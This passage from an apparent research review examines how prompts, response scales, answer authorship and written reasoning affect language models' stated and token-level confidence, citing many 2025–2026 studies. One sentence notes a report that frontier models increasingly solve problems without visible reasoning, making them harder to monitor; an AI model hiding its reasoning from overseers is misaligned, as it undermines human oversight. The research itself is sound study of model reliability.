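Stated confidence was the same in both contexts, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. It ranked answers better than token confidence did in the bare context and worse in the "Guess:" context. The AUROC gap between the two measures changed by 0.189 on average, which is more than its average size in the bare context (0.145). Token AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. A uniform rise in the probabilities would not change AUROC, so the context must have changed the order of the answers.

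The ECE column shows little change because large changes within individual combinations canceled out. The ECE gap between stated and token confidence moved by 0.287 on average, about as much as its size in the bare context (0.304). Whether higher token confidence improves calibration depends on accuracy. A rise in average confidence from 0.15 to 0.73 takes a model that is right 70% of the time from 55 points too low to 3 points too high, but takes one that is right 30% of the time from 15 points too low to 43 points too high. Token confidence was better calibrated in the "Guess:" context in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of those below.

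The 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. Under each metric, which measure was better changed between contexts in eight combinations, counting only those where one measure was clearly better in each context. Counting by point estimates alone gives 13 such reversals under AUROC. The average shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

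Recalibration didn't solve the problem. When Kim and Kang fitted a calibration curve in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was on average 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a curve fitted in the context where it was used, depending on the direction of transfer and the fitting method.

### The instruction to be brief

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, token AUROC was 0.549 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.722 when it also told the model to give only its guess and keep it as short as possible. Requesting a probability barely changed AUROC, which was 0.759 without the request and 0.757 with it when the reply started with "Guess:". The size of each effect depends on the order of the edits, but the instruction to give a short answer made the largest difference in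 both orders they tried.

The reason for the shift is not established, but the most likely one is that a free answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose that after the bare question a model opens with a name only 20% of the time, and half of those openings are "Hinton", which gives that name a token confidence of 0.10. On another question the model opens with a name 5% of the time, but nine-tenths of those openings are the same name, which gives it 0.045. Hinton then has the higher token confidence. If an instruction makes the model always open with a name, the scores become 0.50 and 0.90, and the order reverses. Base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants, loosely fit this explanation. Their shift was smaller, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations, though three of the five base models ignored the requested format on most questions.

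Part of the rise occurs simply because the model chose its answer under the confidence prompt, so the answer tends to be probable there. Kim and Kang also collected answers that the same models gave under the short-answer instruction. For those answers, the AUROC was 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the "Guess:" context and 0.573 in the bare context. Reading an answer in its own prompt therefore seems to help a little, and an instruction to be brief seems to help much more.

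In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with ten wordings of the instruction to answer, and token confidence looked fairly robust. This may be because every wording told the model to be concise, so they did not vary the feature that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment.

Kim and Kang repeated their comparison on two of the datasets using multiple-choice questions with four options and a letter as the answer. The shift averaged only 0.071 under ECE and 0.043 under AUROC. Most of the ECE shift came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and without it the average was 0.027. The ranking of the measures never reversed under AUROC and clearly reversed only once under ECE.

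The bare multiple-choice prompt already included an instruction to give only a letter, so these results don't show that listed options make token confidence robust to the prompt. The matching free-text comparison starts from the short-answer instruction, where the shifts were 0.113 and 0.050, with no clear reversals. Those aren't much larger than the multiple-choice shifts, although they cover four datasets instead of two. Anyone who compares a bare open-ended question with a letter-only multiple-choice question could easily attribute an improvement to the options when it comes from the instruction.

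### Asking about the question or about the answer

Zong and colleagues got lower ECE from stated uncertainty than from stated confidence on open-ended questions, and the reverse on multiple-choice ones. But their two prompts differ in both what the model rates and the direction of the scale. The model rates either "how uncertain you are about the question", where a high number means doubt, or "how sure you are about your answer", where a high number means confidence.

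Asking a model for the probability that its answer is wrong, rather than right, can change its confidence score even when the answer stays the same. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the probability that each answer was wrong. They subtracted this probability from one and compared the result with the models' earlier estimates that the answers were right. The two scores differed by an average of 0.043 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.066 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 4% and 6% of the answers, respectively, crossed a threshold of 0.8.

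Zong and colleagues suggest that confidence does better on multiple-choice questions because the model can eliminate options. If so, confidence should also do better on yes-or-no questions, where eliminating one answer leaves only the other. Their results for models without extra training allow a rough check. Each cell gives the ECE for uncertainty, then for confidence.

| Model | ComparisonQA (multiple-choice) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | MATH-Perturb (open-ended) |
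|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.089 / 0.036 | 0.079 / 0.103 | 0.521 / 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.224 / 0.195 | 0.283 / 0.226 | 0.587 / 0.609 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.331 / 0.326 | 0.247 / 0.261 | 0.473 / 0.480 |

On the yes-or-no questions, two of the three models did better with uncertainty than with confidence, by both AUROC and ECE. After Zong and colleagues trained one of the two, the DeepSeek model, on written critiques of its confidence, it did better with confidence, with an ECE of 0.176 compared with 0.223 for uncertainty. Elimination can't explain this change, because the questions had the same two possible answers before and after training.

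They suggest that uncertainty captures the inherent ambiguity of open-ended questions. But the mathematics problems in the last column have definite answers, and the uncertainty prompt still gave a slightly lower ECE on them. The largest difference on these problems, 0.022 for Qwen, may have little to do with the model's self-ratings. Qwen's accuracy happened to be 1.7 points higher under the uncertainty prompt, which would account for most of the difference if the model was overconfident throughout.

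The overall pattern may still be real, since it appears in averages over five models and six datasets, but these explanations for it are weakly supported. A proper test would use both requests on the same questions, with and without answer options.

### Scales and favorite numbers

The response scale also matters. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those questions.

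Another experiment used a scale from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100. To compare the scales, the researchers subtracted the lowest value from each answer and divided by the range, so a stated 90 becomes 0.90 on the usual scale but (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on the shorter one. Models mostly kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. A model that gives 90 regardless of the scale would therefore look less confident on the shorter one, even though its assessment hadn't changed.

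Models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang measured this with meta-d′, which is the z-score of the share of right answers that get high confidence minus the z-score of the share of wrong answers that do. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones get high confidence, the result is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Moving to the 0–20 scale raised meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains are modest, and the numbers the models give most often may affect them. One of the cut-offs for high confidence was 0.9, and the most common response from two of the models was exactly 90 on the 0–100 scale.

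In smaller models, stated confidence can be almost constant. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, and two models never stated a confidence below 50%. The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower numbers carried some information, but all seven models failed Cacioli's screen for usable confidence scores.

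Cacioli then replaced the percentage with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Most models almost stopped giving the highest ratings, but their accuracy also fell sharply. Five models that had been right on well over half the questions were now right on 0.2% to 4.2%. The other two gave usable responses to only 31% and 14% of the questions.

This result is poor evidence about verbal categories. The percentage prompt told the models that they were answering trivia questions, while the categorical prompt told them to rate "the answer above" without explanation. There was no answer above, and the prompt never asked for one, so the models may have rated their confidence without answering the question. Cacioli also attributes the collapse to this particular prompt rather than to categories in general.

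In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) avoided the problem by putting an answer into the conversation before asking for a rating. A seven-step verbal scale had a lower ECE than percentages in five of their six chat models. The ECE with the verbal scale was still between 0.44 and 0.57, so the ratings remained poorly calibrated.

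### Who gave the answer

The main purpose of that experiment was to see whether a model's confidence depends on who is supposed to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took each option of a multiple-choice question in turn and put it either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They then asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

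| Confidence measure | Increase with options | Increase without options |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 19.6 points |

Changing who appeared to have written the answer affected P(True) about twice as much when the question included answer options as when it didn't. A study of question format could therefore get a different result depending on where it puts the answer in the conversation. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency on multiple-choice questions, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

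Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, because this reduces overconfidence and improves calibration. But they had models rate all four options for each question, and only one was right, so calibrated ratings would have averaged 25%. Depending on the measure, the ratings averaged between 50% and 79% for answers presented as the model's, and between 34% and 61% for answers presented as the user's. Almost anything that lowered the ratings would have reduced the expected calibration error. The improvement therefore doesn't show that models are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers are presented as the user's.

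The wording of the answer also affects the stated confidence. Kim and Kang put answers they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list, although both were correct. The models also used the standard form far more often in their own answers. Across all datasets, they gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same confidence. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form as the correct answer on TriviaQA, the models gave the wrong answer slightly more confidence than the correct one.

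When asked for its confidence, a model rates an answer in its own words if the question is free-text, but one in the test-writer's words if it is multiple-choice. A difference in stated confidence between the formats could therefore come partly from how familiar the wording is to the model.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A researcher can also ask for a decision instead of a number. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and confidence ratings from 0 to 100 from 33 models on 1,500 four-option MMLU questions. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test of 524 questions, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The AUROCs from the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.00.

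Some models did much better on one measure than on the other. On the separate keep-or-withdraw test, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong ones, yet each model's numerical confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed Cacioli's screen on that test, but their numerical confidence had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

The two tests used different questions, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the request. It is also imprecise, because with 20 models a 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.45, and some models made very few mistakes on the keep-or-withdraw test (DeepSeek-R1 made six).

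Even on identical questions, decisions to keep answers and stated confidence could give different results for a model with a single internal confidence in each answer. Suppose that confidence is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.7 for every wrong one. If the model keeps every answer above 0.5, it keeps them all, and its decisions have an AUROC of 0.50, whereas the confidence numbers would have an AUROC of 1.00 if it stated them. A model could also make sensible decisions but state a confidence of 95 for every answer, as the small models in Cacioli's other study nearly did.

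The software that extracts the number can also cause errors. In the first version of the atlas, the extraction script found no number in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 responses and filled in 50 each time. This made the model's confidence look uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.53. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC was 0.80.

### One confidence or several

These results could mean either that the model has no single level of confidence and each request produces a different quantity, or that it has one and many requests measure it poorly.

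Meyer and colleagues conclude that the methods don't measure one latent quantity, but their results don't require that conclusion. DeepSeek Flash answered 91% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, but when asked separately for the probability that the same answer was true, it gave an average of only 0.78. Both measures still ranked answers well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92. One quantity reported on two scales could easily produce this pattern, though the similar AUROCs don't prove that it did, especially with only nine wrong answers.

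If the problem is how confidence is measured, a better request should recover information without any change to the model. A different request did this for token confidence, raising its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757 for the same answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports that in small models, the entropy of the token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. So a model whose stated confidence is always 95% may still have useful information about its chance of being right.

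Stated confidence fits this account less well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that in four models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token confidence's ability to predict commitment was closely linked to its ability to predict correctness. The residual part of stated confidence still predicted commitment, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. If stated and token confidence were both noisy readings of one estimate of correctness, that residual should not predict commitment so much better than correctness.

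Kumaran also altered the activations of one model, Gemma 4, along a direction specific to stated confidence, and this changed how often it abstained. Stated confidence and abstention are both responses to instructions, so a general habit of sounding sure could affect both, but a habit of wording alone would not easily explain this result.

A good AUROC doesn't show what stated confidence measures, because a score can predict correctness without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on each question's difficulty, and it had an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would be the same for the answers "Hinton" and "Sugeno". The small difference that Kim and Kang found between right and plausible wrong answers suggests that stated confidence is also partly insensitive to the answer.

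Bad readings therefore seem to explain much of the instability in token confidence, while stated confidence probably mixes an estimate of correctness with a readiness to commit to an answer. Listing options could affect that readiness directly. In Chhikara's SimpleQA experiment, GPT-4o almost stopped skipping questions when it was given options. But its implied average confidence didn't rise, so if the options made it readier to commit, something else must have offset the effect on its stated confidence.

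## What confidence measures after the model has reasoned

A model that reasons in writing settles on its answer over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Its confidence can be very different when measured before the reasoning than when measured after it.

### Averaging over reasoning traces

Call the question *q*, the written reasoning (the trace) *r* and the answer *a*. The overall probability of *a*, introduced earlier, is an average over every trace the model might write:

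$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

Suppose a model answers a two-option question ten times. Six reasoning traces end in A and four in B, and just before writing each answer, the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The token confidence in any single trace's answer is 0.99, whether that answer is A or B.

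The entropy of the answer is 0.67 nats before the reasoning and 0.06 nats after it, and both numbers are correct. The drop means that about 92% of the initial uncertainty comes from which argument the model happens to write.

If A is the right answer, the usual measures would ideally give these values:

| Measure | What it estimates | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after one trace | Chance of writing this answer after this trace | 0.99 for A or for B |
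| Sampling agreement | Chance of reaching the most common answer from the question | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence before reasoning | Chance that the model will solve the question | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | Chance that this particular answer is right | 1 after an A trace, 0 after a B trace |

If a model answers the same question ten times and gets six right, a forecast made before the reasoning has the same value for all ten attempts. Even a perfect forecast therefore can't separate the right attempts from the wrong ones. Confidence stated after the reasoning could separate them, though it isn't guaranteed to.

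When a model picks a letter without reasoning, the letter's probability already accounts for every answer the model might give. After reasoning, the comparable number is the average across traces, 0.60. A researcher who compares the direct probability with the 0.99 from one trace would find a large rise in confidence even if reasoning did not change how often the model picks A.

### Multiple-choice answers with and without reasoning

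*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compares models' confidence in their answers with and without reasoning on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only a letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning and then a letter. The average probability of the chosen letter rose with reasoning in all seven models. It rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise.

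The table gives the ECE for five of the models. The last two columns cover only the questions where a model chose the same letter both times.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoned | Same letter, direct | Same letter, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
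| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The same-letter columns are more informative because accuracy there is identical with and without reasoning, so only the probabilities can have changed the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE rose with reasoning in all seven models. Over all questions, the two GPT models were better calibrated with reasoning, apparently because reasoning corrected some of their answers.

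The Brier scores suggest that the probabilities became extreme after reasoning. With reasoning, the Brier score is almost exactly twice the ECE in every model (0.22 and 0.11 for GPT-4o, 0.37 and 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini). A model that always gives its choice a probability near 1 would produce this pattern if Fu and colleagues summed the Brier score over all four options, as the size of the scores suggests. Its ECE would be about equal to its error rate, and its Brier score would be about twice that.

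Small differences between confidence values near 100% may still be informative. In one example, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave it 94%, while sound reasoning led to values above 99%. But in another, the model argued that a slow heartbeat is a symptom of anaphylaxis, then correctly chose it as the option that is not a symptom. Its confidence was still about 10 points higher than when it answered directly.

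All seven models came out in 2024 or earlier, and none had the special training that current reasoning models get. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in newer models that take images. Reasoning worsened the ECE of token confidence in most settings, for example from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems. It is harder to say whether the strongest current models behave the same way, because the makers of closed reasoning models generally don't give outsiders access to the token probabilities needed to repeat the test (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning about Uncertainty*).

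### How reasoning can improve stated confidence

Stated confidence often gets better with reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten ranges. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on every calibration metric. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 points less accurate than the chat version, but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

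The three exceptions, all in AUROC, came from multiple-choice sets. Yoon and colleagues explain that the chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when they had to choose the nearest one, so the options gave them some evidence of their own errors.

To see when the improvement happens, the researchers cut each trace off after every tenth of its length and made the model answer at that point. On the factual questions, accuracy hardly changed along the way. The stated confidence of the reasoning models generally got steadily better, while that of the chat models showed no consistent improvement. The researchers then edited one model's traces and had it answer again. The results on TriviaQA were:

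| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the trace argued only for the final answer, ECE was slightly worse than with no reasoning. The averaging formula suggests that this is because a one-sided trace contains no evidence of how easily the model could have reached a different answer. If the model considers B before settling on A, the trace contains some of that evidence, and the model's stated confidence can reflect it. Fu and colleagues' prompt included a worked example with a few straightforward steps, so it probably produced mostly one-sided traces.

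Without hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Yoon and colleagues attribute this separation to the model using almost only two values, 95% and 65%, which happened to divide the answers well. Consistent with this result, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found in 15,282 traces from 15 models that training a model to reason made it acknowledge uncertainty more often. Those acknowledgements often didn't predict whether the answer was right, and some went with wrong answers. Hedging may therefore lower a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which improves the ECE of an overconfident model without identifying its errors.

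In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned before answering. They gave it 270 questions, removing the answer options from any that were multiple-choice. They cut the reasoning off when the token budget ran out and added "Wait," to make the model continue if it stopped early. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning and reached 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens, as average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80% while confidence in right ones stayed near 95%.

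On the factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Ten short answers without reasoning used a similar number of tokens in total, and their semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89. One long trace and ten short answers may therefore provide much of the same information, because both bring out alternative answers.

Podolak and Verma also gave the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's answers. With long traces, the entropy of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to draw on and that the percentage it states summarizes the trace. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they differed on many questions. Also,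 a model trained to reason at length may give unreliable confidence scores without reasoning just because it has rarely had to answer that way.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence before reasoning, $P(\text{correct}\mid q)$, and after it, $P(\text{correct}\mid q,r,a)$, where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. During training, a model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. If 20 were right, the target for its confidence before reasoning was 20/32, or 0.625, in all 32 cases. The target for its confidence after reasoning was 1 for each right solution and 0 for each wrong one.

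On new mathematics problems, the average confidence of the trained models was:

| Model and outcome | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, right answers | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| 7B, wrong answers | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| 30B, right answers | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| 30B, wrong answers | 0.912 | 0.646 |

The larger model's confidence fell even when its answer was right, but the fall mostly removed overconfidence. If confidence is well calibrated both before and after reasoning, both averages must match the same accuracy over many questions. The 30B model was right about 82% of the time. Weighting the rows by that figure gives an average confidence of 0.93 before reasoning and 0.83 after it. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers also widened, from 0.02 to 0.22.

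Confidence before reasoning transferred poorly to other questions. On SimpleQA, without answer options, the 30B model was right only 5% of the time, yet before reasoning its confidence averaged 0.88 both on questions it later got right and on those it got wrong. After reasoning, its confidence was lower but still far too high, at 0.53 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones.

To test whether the two numbers need different targets, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. ECE got worse on all three question sets outside mathematics, for both models. On the mathematics problems, it rose from 0.022 to 0.087 in the larger model and fell slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, in the smaller one. This supports treating the two numbers as different quantities. However, the paper describes the swapped run as 400 steps of one stage and 100 of the next, while the normal 30B run had 100 and 400. The training schedule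 may therefore explain part of the larger model's result.

Models without this training give more varied results. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it, then showed them their answer and asked how likely it was to be right.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
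| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

On the mathematics problems, Claude's confidence predicted success no better than chance beforehand and fairly well afterwards. On the logic puzzles, its ECE worsened by more than the margins of error, while GPT-5.4's improved by about 0.20. GPT-5.4's AUROC barely changed on those puzzles, so its confidence came closer to its accuracy overall without becoming much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

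### Why studies of longer reasoning disagree

Mei and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer with low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE of stated confidence by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE got worse. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen on both sets, by about 5 points on GPQA, where accuracy rose faster, and by more than accuracy on SimpleQA.

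Format could also play a part. SimpleQA was the only open-ended set, while the other four sets in the study were multiple-choice. But SimpleQA is also hard and tests recall of facts, which reasoning does little to improve. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so the models' average confidence in their wrong answers rose by the same amounts. This doesn't show that confidence became less useful for finding errors, because confidence in right answers may have risen as well.

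*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect for longer reasoning. Models had to find every solution to a problem, such as every timetable without a clash, and then state their confidence in the full list. Longer traces went with lower confidence, and models that reasoned at length were better calibrated than those that reasoned briefly. If a model keeps finding new timetables, its list may well be missing others. Two of the three comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, so reasoning length wasn't the only difference.

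Two papers that warn against long reasoning provide less evidence than their titles suggest. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger thinking budget. But the model was guessing how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports, not rating its own answers. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, so calibration improved, contrary to the title. The paper also reports average confidence more than 25 points above accuracy at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

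The choice of measure explains a large part of the disagreement. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, the same models answered the same questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the ECE of sampling agreement in all 16 settings but worsened that of token confidence in most of them. Token confidence had the lowest ECE of the three measures tested in 13 settings without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 with reasoning. Reasoning would produce this pattern if it moved uncertainty from the final token into the choice of reasoning trace. Agreement could still be poorly calibrated after the improvement, with an ECE of 0.54 for Gemma 3 4B on one set of exam questions.

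But the measure can't explain why results for stated confidence also differ. Training affects them too. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded the 7B model only for correct answers, the AUROC of its stated confidence on mathematics fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from errors. When they also rewarded accurate confidence, the AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.81, depending on the method. Training a model to reason is therefore not enough to make its stated confidence informative.

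Training isn't always necessary to improve a model's confidence estimates. Yoon and colleagues showed three chat models three examples of exploratory reasoning and asked them to reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing the reasoning models to continue past their usual stopping point did not reliably improve results.

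The task strongly affects ECE because it determines whether accuracy keeps up with confidence. But the task can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.4 and Claude moved in opposite directions on the same logic puzzles. For stated confidence, the most plausible account is that reasoning helps when it brings up real alternatives and the model has learned to lower its confidence in response, and hurts when the model mostly adds arguments for its first idea. The editing experiment supports the part about alternatives, but only in one model and on factual questions.

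### When confidence measures the length of the trace

Some methods score the whole trace instead of the final answer. One of them, DeepConf, computes a confidence at every token from the probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates:

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

This number is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the log probabilities of the other 19 are then very negative. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average. A system can then discard low-scoring traces before taking a majority vote.

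In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested the method on 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The AUROC measured how well the score separated right from wrong traces for the same problem, similar to separating the A traces from the B traces in the opening example.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
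| Length alone (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The score was no better than chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length. A longer trace has more opportunities to reach a low point, and confidence drifts too slowly for averaging over 2,048 tokens to smooth it out. The score fell by 0.74 when Mallappa extended the measured part of long MATH500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the confidence values within each trace, which removes the slow drift, reduced that drop to 0.15.

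A score that depends on length can still be useful, since shorter traces are more often right, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the model's confidence. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The result also may not hold for much larger models on harder problems, where DeepConf's developers reported gains.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a measure computed from the written reasoning may miss the process that determined the answer.

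### How many traces are enough

Sampling several traces gets around the problem of the single 0.99, but each additional trace can cost thousands of tokens. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured what the extra traces add. They used three open reasoning models and 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. Stated confidence was the average over the traces that gave the majority answer, and the combined score was the plain average of stated confidence and agreement. The AUROCs were:

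| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 trace | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 traces | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 traces | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 traces | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 traces | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 traces | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two traces did better than either measure alone from eight. Agreement between two traces can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie, and stated confidence breaks the ties. This is probably part of the reason for the result. In the opening example, two traces give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which makes agreement 1 even though its long-run value is 0.60. With eight traces, its standard error would still be about 0.17.

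Del and colleagues also ran one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, with low and high reasoning effort. For the same total number of tokens, agreement predicted correctness much less well at high effort than at low effort. Longer traces may resolve more of the uncertainty before the answer, leaving fewer disagreements to count. But a fixed number of tokens also allows fewer long traces than short ones, and that alone would make agreement noisier.

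These figures are all AUROCs, so they don't measure calibration. They also show no clear effect of question format. With two traces, agreement had an AUROC of 0.66 on multiple-choice mathematics, compared with 0.63 on GSM8K's school problems and 0.83 on AIME's competition problems, both of which asked for a number. The AIME set had only 60 problems.

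## Whether hidden-state signals carry over between formats

Wording, preferences for certain answer letters and a tendency to state 95% confidence all affect a model's output. A hidden-state probe uses the model's activations instead, so it might avoid these effects and measure the same thing in every format, depending on how researchers train the probe.

### Training a probe

The researcher starts with questions that the model has answered and a grader has marked. For each question, the researcher saves the hidden state at one token and one layer. The simplest probe then needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the states of the questions a model got right and of those it got wrong, and score a new state *h* by its position along the line between the two averages:

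$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{\bigl(h-\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{right}}+\mu_{\text{wrong}})\bigr)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

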